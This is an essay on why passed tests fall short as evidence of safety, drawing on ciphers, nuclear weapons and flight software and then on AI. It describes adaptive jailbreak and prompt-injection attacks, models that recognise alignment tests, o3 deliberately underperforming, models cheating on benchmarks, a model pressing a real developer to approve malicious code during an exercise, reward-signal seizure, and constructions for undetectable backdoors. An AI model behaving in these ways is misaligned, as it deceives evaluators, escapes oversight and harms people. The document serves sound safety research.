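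To Anderson, what the tester wants matters more than whether the evidence comes from a test. He calls reviews by people who want a system to pass "essentially useless" compared with the work of people who are seriously trying to break it. NASA paid contractors a bonus for every bug they found in the software for crewed space flight, and Sandia and the NSA competed to find flaws in each other's designs for nuclear command and control.

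Cryptographers are still right to distrust tests by anyone who is not trying hard to break the system. Schneier overstates the point when he says that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw. Claude found two flaws in lean-zip partly by feeding it millions of altered inputs.

### A billion hours without an enemy

Sandia's engineers concluded that testing alone could not establish that a warhead was safe, even from fires and lightning strikes, which involve no adversary. Flight software is a second case without an adversary, and it weakens the argument of critics who cite aviation as a field that relies on tests.

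US regulators have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying roughly 3,300 hours a year, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it has to cover every kind of failure if it came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft.

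In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a figure directly. Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The chance that it fails at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or about Ktp when p is tiny. In their example, the program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At 10 inputs a second it handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so p has to be about 2.8 × 10^−15.

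The mean time to failure is then 10 hours divided by 10^−9, or 10^10 hours. Engineers running one copy of the program would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

The regulators' limit of one failure per billion hours is ten times looser. By the 3/n rule, engineers would still need three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

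Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free test. The observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely. They weight each rate λ by e^(−λT), the chance that a program with that rate would survive a T-hour test, and average over all rates. The chance of surviving another t hours is then T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion.

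An observer who trusted the developers more could be more optimistic, but the optimism would come mostly from that trust. In one example, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, an observer gives a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Fixing each bug as it appears makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent failures first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

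Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions produce. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

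Butler and Finelli show that a test could easily miss this. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, there would be about a 92% chance of no joint failure in a 100-year test, even though the system would be a thousand times less reliable than its designers believed. Weapons designers face the same problem when they multiply the failure rates of two barriers, but they can at least point to the different materials and mechanisms in each. Software teams have no comparable physical argument that two groups of people will make different mistakes.

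Faster testing helps. Butler and Finelli noted that a system that receives few inputs needs far fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years for a program that receives one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that receives one a month. Faster testing could therefore be useful for an emergency shutdown system, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong.

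Computers have also become much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports running 320 tests a second on a single processor core. At that speed, one core could take just four hours to run the 4.61 million tests needed to support a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence. If flight software ran equally fast and each second of flight required 10 inputs, 10,000 cores could simulate three billion flight hours in about 13 months.

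Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has moved the limits, but say they never proposed a fixed one. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges its results can be trusted. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the judging program cannot recognise a dangerous output, running another billion tests would not reduce that chance. The simulator would also have to reproduce rare conditions about as often as they occur in real flights, and nobody knows those frequencies to one part in a billion.

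Aviation authorities have therefore not asked for a measured failure rate for software. The guidance Littlewood and Strigini quote says the results of available methods do not justify the necessary confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an industrial standard that recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

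Developers must instead meet a set of objectives, 71 for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that developers do this mostly by examining requirements, specifications and code. Assessors do not expect to find faults at this stage, and finding one would cast doubt on how the developers had worked. This is a design argument supported by tests, and it falls well short of proof. When Britain certified the Airbus A320, an official in charge of avionics admitted that his agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software, according to *design for validation*.

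### Three conditions that defeat test-based trust

These cases suggest three separate reasons why a clean test record may not be enough. People may be searching for inputs that make the system fail. The tolerable failure rate may be too low to measure. Or conditions in use may differ from those in the tests.

Each can make testing insufficient without the other two. The British bank could have tolerated a little fraud, and its cards worked in ordinary cash machines, but a criminal went looking for the flaw. Flight software has no adversary, but even with a perfect simulator its developers would need an enormous number of tests. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, was dangerous if its operator changed the settings too quickly. *Assurance and Sustainability* reports that its software bugs killed three patients and injured three more. A trial with slow, careful operators could have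 missed the problem, while fast typists might have found it within days.

If none of the three conditions holds, tests can be enough. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests, which would take about two and a half minutes at 320 a second. The tests must resemble real emergencies, and the program that judges the results must work.

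Mathematically, an adversary is a special case of use that differs from the tests, since an attacker also draws inputs from a different distribution, but the remedies differ. When hospital staff type faster than the testers did, the manufacturer can watch them work and write better tests. But burglars who learn which attacks a laboratory tries can use others, so the laboratory has to keep looking for new ones.

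| | Do people search for failing inputs? | Is the tolerable failure rate too low to measure? | Does use differ from the tests? | Main support besides passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Yes | Yes, an attacker should have no realistic chance | Partly: attackers may bring new mathematics or time the computer | Security margins and reductions |
| Secure kernels | Yes | Yes, one flaw can expose the whole machine | Partly: new hardware and programs can behave in untested ways | Small size and machine-checked proof |
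| Nuclear accident safety | No | Yes, one in a million per accident | Yes, nobody can sample future accidents | Barriers that fail predictably |
| Flight software | No | Yes, about one in a billion per hour | Partly: sensors fail and pilots react in unexpected ways | Review of requirements, design and code |

Two of the four cases have no adversary, but in all four the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure by ordinary trials. That explains the distrust of tests in all four better than the presence of an adversary does. The pattern partly reflects the choice of cases, since a failure in any of them could be disastrous. Locks, by comparison, have adversaries but modest stakes, and insurers accept tests of them.

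The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a system can face conditions in use that its engineers did not examine. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor of a type that birds and ground crews often damage. When the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the aircraft's nose down so strongly that the pilots had to pull back with a force of about 50 kilograms to stay level. Boeing's safety analysis had not anticipated this, the pilots had no training for it, and 346 people died in two crashes.

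### What follows from the distrust of tests

Even if every field with an adversary distrusted tests, it would not follow that fields without one can trust them. Quintin Pope may be right that most fields manage without the suspicious habits of computer security, but that could be because they tolerate more failures or have good physical theories, not because they lack an adversary. Someone who proved that AI models have no adversary would still have to show that the models' failure rates can be measured and that the tests resemble real use.

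If tests are not enough, these fields have to add something, which could be a design argument, a safety margin, attacks by hostile experts or a proof about one small part. It does not have to be full verification. Littlewood and Strigini, who are as sceptical of testing as anyone, did not think proofs would make up for the limits of testing. In 1993 they warned of mistaken proofs and inaccurate models, the problems that OCB2 and Spectre later exposed. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

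Engineers can also rely less on any single component. The British limit of one failure in 10,000 demands encourages plant designers to add separate safety systems, so that no program has to be nearly perfect.

Littlewood and Strigini disagree with people who use their argument to defend existing practice. Those people reason that if nobody can measure a software failure rate, regulators are right to certify software without one. Littlewood and Strigini think that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, regulators should say so. Society can then decide not to use the system, to use it despite the doubt, or to set a less demanding requirement for its first years in service. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

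## Does an AI system count as an adversary to those who test it?

An adversary can spoil a test of an AI model in two ways. Outsiders can look for inputs that make the model do what its developers forbid, or the model itself can behave differently when it detects a test, so that its results do not predict its behaviour in use. Outside attackers certainly exist, but people disagree about whether engineers should treat the model as an adversary too.

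### Defences that passed their designers' tests

In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Other researchers soon published defences that seemed to stop the attack.

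Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees from one leading conference. Seven worked by disrupting the calculation an attacker uses to find pictures that fool the network. Those pictures still existed, and an attacker could find them by estimating the missing numbers. The researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. When each of the six was used alone, the network's accuracy on attacked pictures was between 0% and 9%.

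Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get forbidden help from the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for somebody else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but designers usually test their defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic attack program run with little computing power.

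Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attackers that adapt. Their programs scored each attempt and used the result to improve the next. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

The attackers broke all 12 defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%. Two defences that restructure the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against a defence that relied on a hidden check, attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time when they knew the design. This gap illustrates why Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume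 that the enemy knows the system. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every case.

These figures do not show how much effort an attack takes. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they note that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. A laboratory's certification that a lock resists attack for ten minutes is more useful to a buyer than a success rate.

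### Have the defences improved?

OpenAI now trains its models against automated attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document for a new model, reports that the share of prompt injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, so it had not simply memorised the attacks.

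If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 18 attempts at the old rate and 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but a program can easily make 330 attempts, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer. Progress has also been uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card for the models OpenAI released in November. OpenAI had found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted what the models would refuse.

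There may be no permanent fix for adversarial prompts. In June 2026 NIST announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand all of them. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's argument that no finite set of axioms can settle every question in mathematics. It shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find one. Ciphers in everyday use also have keys that unlock them, and users are safe as long as finding the key takes an attacker too long.

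Vassilev therefore wants successful prompts to take attackers too much effort to find. He recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery. The Air Force's panel rejected a similar cycle of attack and repair in 1972, because nobody could tell when they had found the last hole. Vassilev accepts that there will always be another hole, so his method can limit the damage without showing that the model is secure.

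### Should engineers plan for a hostile model?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks an AI system doesn't have to be an adversary, and should not be one if its developers do everything right. But he doubts they will, and wants them to examine a design as if an intelligent opponent were searching it for flaws.

He reasons that a capable system searches for ways to achieve its goal and may find one that its designers missed. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. It would be following its design exactly, without malfunction or ill will.

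Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that most fields get by without the habits of computer security. He also argued that security is a poor guide to machine learning in particular, because machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together the changes from separate rounds of training, and still have a working model, whereas swapping two steps in a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it.

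This argument is about robustness to changes that nobody chose for their harmful effect. A network can keep working after its layers are rearranged and still fail on an input that an attacker designed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing the defences of language models is more like computer security than earlier research on images, because expert attackers often tailor an attack to one defence by hand. But Pope was mainly concerned with whether models will have the goals their developers want, and a successful jailbreak does not settle that question.

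A better argument for Pope's side is that developers make the model, so they can try not to build an opponent, whereas a bank cannot choose its burglars. Yudkowsky would agree with the aim. But developers then have to check whether they succeeded, using a test that works even if the model is an opponent.

As with ciphers that survive public attack, a clean record lowers the risk only if the testers had a good chance of finding a flaw. If part of a model's flaw is that it recognises tests and behaves well during them, that chance could be close to zero, and the risk would stay almost the same however many tests the model passed.

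### Does security culture notice only failures?

Other critics complain that security specialists notice failures and overlook successes. Someone who warns of ten dangers gets credit for the one that happens, and people forget the other nine. Dismissing a danger that proves real makes a specialist look foolish. Specialists therefore have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong, which may lead their audience to overestimate the risk.

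This is a good reason to distrust a collection of anecdotes, but a weaker reason to distrust studies that report how many systems they tested. Athalye and colleagues reported that two of the nine defences they tested did not have the flaw they were looking for. One of the two trains a network on attacked pictures. The network was still 47% accurate under attack, and they found no reason to reject the designers' claims. The sample in the 2025 study is less representative, because the researchers chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques.

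People also forget security failures. *Security Mindset* cites the example of the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, yet its share price soon recovered.

Counting the successes fairly can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search found four, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system.

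### How models come to recognise tests

A model can learn to recognise tests without having a hostile aim. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of one of its older models, o3, during a stage of training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. During this stage, the share of cases in which it recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind.

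The researchers think this happens because reasoning about grading helps a model score well on many kinds of task. They note that such reasoning is not harmful in itself. In many of the alignment tests, o3's rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose during this training, so the model was not simply behaving well for the testers. In earlier experiments, however, recognising a test could change how often it misbehaved.

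Safety training did not reliably solve the problem. In one test, the share of cases with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

The same doubt applies to a result from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many but mentioned it less often.

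### How much does recognition distort the results?

The effect depends on how many tests the model recognises. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one. If such a model passes 3,000 tests, then by the 3/n rule its failure rate across the tests is below 1 in 1,000, but its failure rate in real use could be higher.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on its failure rate in real use |
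|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20.6% | 1 in 790 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.72% | 36% |

The test record loses little value if a model recognises a fifth of the tests, but it becomes almost worthless if the model recognises nearly all of them. The last figure in the table is realistic, since Digital Today reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.2 recognised its existing tests with 99.72% probability. Such a model would mistake only about eight of the 3,000 tests for real use.

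Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this by putting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

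The experiment took a couple of days and covered one situation, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who used only tests that Fable 5.2 recognised could underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of about five.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports a related change. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, since recognising tests may have raised the newer model's scores. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but that is a lot to infer from comparing two models.

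The UK AI Security Institute ran 43 trials of Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of them, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. It pressed a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Better scores alone cannot settle this, because either cause would produce them.

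The opposite mistake can also be dangerous, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take risks that it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had accidentally connected it to the open internet.

### Trusting a model because it is not capable enough

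Anthropic argued that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked.

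The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, listing as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

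Limited ability is a sound reason to trust a model, because a model that cannot carry out a harmful plan will not do so, whatever its goals are. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of danger from automated AI research.

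The argument also requires an accurate measure of what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but a model can also hide its abilities. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score would stop the company from releasing it. The finished model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before safety training. If a model did this in a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators could wrongly conclude that it was too weak to do harm.

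### What remains if the model has no hostile aim

Suppose that developers somehow knew that a model had no hostile aim. The three conditions that defeat test-based trust could all still hold.

Even if the model were not an adversary, outsiders would still search for inputs that make it fail. Adaptive attackers broke the defences in the 2025 study without needing an adversarial model.

Conditions in use would also still differ from test conditions, and a model that has learned to recognise tests can widen the gap without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers can narrow it. Digital Today reports that OpenAI built tests that closely imitate real use, which sharply reduced how often its models recognised them. The risk predicted from these tests was within a factor of ten of the risk after release for every attack technique except one. These predictions were rough, but OpenAI could compare them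 with what happened without knowing anything about the model's motives.

A hostile model would make tests harder to disguise, because it could look for new signs of a test as developers removed the old ones. Training could have a similar effect even if the model isn't hostile. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may end up rewarding it for recognising the tests.

Whether the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure depends on the harm. Developers can measure whether a model gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions. But suppose a model carries out 100 million tasks a day, and its developer will accept at most one catastrophic action in ten years. The limit is then about one in 365 billion tasks, and by the 3/n rule the developer would need more than a trillion representative tests without a failure.

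All three conditions therefore hold for a widely used model that could do catastrophic harm, even if it is not an adversary. For a model that sorts a company's holiday photographs, a developer can measure an acceptable error rate, and few people have a reason to attack it. The developer's main task is to make the test photographs resemble the ones employees take.

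## Which of these methods could be used on AI systems?

Developers of powerful, widely used models need more evidence than passed tests. The methods available from the older fields are public attack, reductions, formal verification, and barriers that fail predictably. Each works only under certain conditions, which cryptographers and weapons designers had to work to create.

### A target that keeps changing

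Surviving public attack is weak evidence of security unless the design stays the same for years. Cryptographers have been attacking the same ten rounds of AES since 1998, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Resistance to jailbreaks declined between those two releases, so how well one model withstood attack is only partial evidence about the next.

Releases may become even more frequent. OpenAI says in *updating our preparedness framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. So outside experts cannot spend years on each version. Continuous updates, which NIST's Apostol Vassilev recommends as a defence against jailbreaks, also make existing evidence out of date.

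Public attack also requires a published design. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Attackers can then calculate which changes to an input do the most damage and try millions of them in private. With a closed model, they can only send prompts and read the replies, and the company can block their accounts or change the model without telling them. Open-weight models therefore get more thorough testing, and a downloaded copy never changes, but the developer cannot recall that copy when someone finds a flaw.

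Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of near-gibberish that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT.

Even with open weights, outsiders learn less about a language model than they learn about a cipher from its specification. Daemen and Rijmen can explain every step of AES, but nobody chose a language model's individual weights. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare AI with the history of computer security and note that a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which developers often cannot publish for legal or ethical reasons. They add that publishing the measure a developer optimises can make it easier to game, a difficulty with no good parallel in security. AES did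 not get weaker when NIST published its criteria, but a model trained on published safety tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Hall and colleagues also report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have had to redact their findings. Software companies once treated security researchers in much the same way, but many now pay them to report bugs.

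AI companies have begun to give some outsiders access to their systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.

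This is closer to Sandia and the NSA attacking each other's designs than to the AES competition, because a few teams see a great deal and everyone else has to trust them. Their findings could still be good evidence, especially if the teams publish their failed attacks and how much effort went into them, as CIRG asked AI companies to do in cryptography.

Developers could also keep part of the system the same while the models change, such as a filter or a sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted part of a computer. Outsiders could then test that part for years by attacking it.

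### What would "aligned" have to mean?

A reduction needs a precise definition of the property and a problem that people believe is hard. AI developers have neither for alignment.

Suppose a programmer tells an AI model to make a failing set of software tests pass, and the model deletes the tests. It has followed the instruction, but probably not the programmer's intention. If the programmer did want the tests gone, to hide a fault from a customer, then the model has served its user but harmed someone else. People who define alignment as obedience, as serving the user's intentions, or as avoiding harm will disagree about whether the model behaved well. They also disagree about whose values to judge it by.

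The referee in the left-or-right game can settle any result by looking at the coin, but the referee in an alignment game would have to judge whether an action was harmful, and no one has written exact rules for that.

Security engineers have a similar problem, because they cannot write one specification of "secure" for every system. Hall and colleagues explain that engineers instead write a threat model, which states what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and what it does not protect. They think AI researchers have paid too little attention to that last part. A developer could state a narrow property in this way, such as "the model cannot send data outside this network", and a referee could check it.

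A security proof for a language model would still lack a hard mathematical problem to rest on. A cryptographer builds a scheme around a problem such as factoring or one involving lattices, but a developer trains a language model to predict text and then to produce answers that score well. Someone can jailbreak the model without solving any problem that mathematicians thought was hard. The most striking reductions in machine learning instead prove that a dishonest developer can hide a flaw.

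### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model, then secretly sells applicants instructions for getting their loans approved by changing a few of the least significant digits in the amount they request.

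The first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.

The proof is a reduction like Bob's. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. So if forging is infeasible, finding the backdoor by running tests is too, however the tester chooses them. Someone who read the model's code might notice the checker but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

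The second construction also withstands inspection of the code and weights, but it works only for certain simple networks. In one of these, training starts with a layer of random numbers and never changes them. The company draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the network's answer. Anyone who could tell the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve a problem about general lattices, without the repeating structure that Anthropic's November algorithm exploits.

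This backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. The first backdoor does not have this weakness.

The theorems are about what a dishonest trainer can do. They show that if a buyer does not trust the trainer, no efficient examination of the finished model can establish in general that it has no backdoor. They do not show that honest training produces backdoors, and a working signature checker is very unlikely to appear by accident. Nor do they show that testers will miss the ordinary flaws of a model trained in good faith, since nobody has used cryptography to hide those.

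The second proof also doesn't cover large language models. One reason, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), is that the proof compares a rigged network with an honestly trained one, and nobody has a formula for how the weights of an honestly trained large model should be distributed. Researchers have been extending the result, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern image classifiers.

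*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version for networks with many layers. The proof requires a random, fixed first layer, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers. The backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs as almost identical, and an inspector with unlimited computing power would still have little chance of detecting it.

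Every network of this kind, even an honestly trained one, contains pairs of inputs that it wrongly treats as nearly the same. Finding such a pair is infeasible for anyone without the backdoor, whether tester or attacker. Users of a cipher rely on the same kind of infeasibility.

The results are more encouraging for an honest developer who trains on data that someone else has tampered with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who can only mislabel training examples. The model has to learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger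 and may not get any until after an attack.

A buyer can try to check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the buyer could supply the random numbers, or demand a proof that the trainer drew them fairly and followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training, and the proof helps only if the buyer knows what the procedure should be. Honeywell had a similar problem with the trap door in Multics.

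### Certificates for small changes

Formal verification needs a specification and a model of whatever the system interacts with. For an image classifier, the specification can be as simple as requiring that tiny changes to a picture do not change the answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a proof of this property for a method called randomised smoothing.

The method adds random noise to a picture, asks the network what it sees, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. Suppose the network answers "cat" on a fraction p of the noisy copies. An attacker who alters the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of "cat" answers cannot fall very far. It must stay above half as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

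R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. If σ is 0.5 and the network answers "cat" 90% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.64. No attack within that distance can change the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The proof relies on a test, because the only practical way to estimate p is to run the network on perhaps 100,000 noisy copies of the input. Unusually, this test meets the conditions behind the 3/n rule. The defender draws the noise, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the distribution in the theorem.

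The guarantee is narrow. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes up to a distance of 0.5, and for 12% up to a distance of 3. They measure distance by squaring the change in each colour value, which runs from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A typical picture has about 150,000 such values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the picture by about 1.5. Changing a 20-by-20-pixel patch from black to white moves it by about 35.

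The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a network that consistently labels a cat as a dog can still be certified. Goldwasser and colleagues found that smoothing protects against a backdoor only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A dishonest trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

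A small change is hard to define for language, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request. Researchers have still certified defences against particular changes. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter that checks a prompt, then checks it again after deleting its last word fragment, its last two, and so on up to a limit. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding gibberish shorter than that limit to the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter catches these disguised requests at least as often as plain ones. The proof does not cover attackers who reword the request.

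### Guarantees about a modelled world

A more ambitious plan would extend proofs from pictures to actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls for three components: a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world.

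For example, an AI might control an insulin pump (the numbers here are invented). The world model predicts that each unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by between 1.5 and 3 points, and the specification forbids levels below 4. If the level is now 9, one unit leaves it at 6 or higher, so the verifier allows the dose. Two units could lower it to 3, so the verifier rejects that dose.

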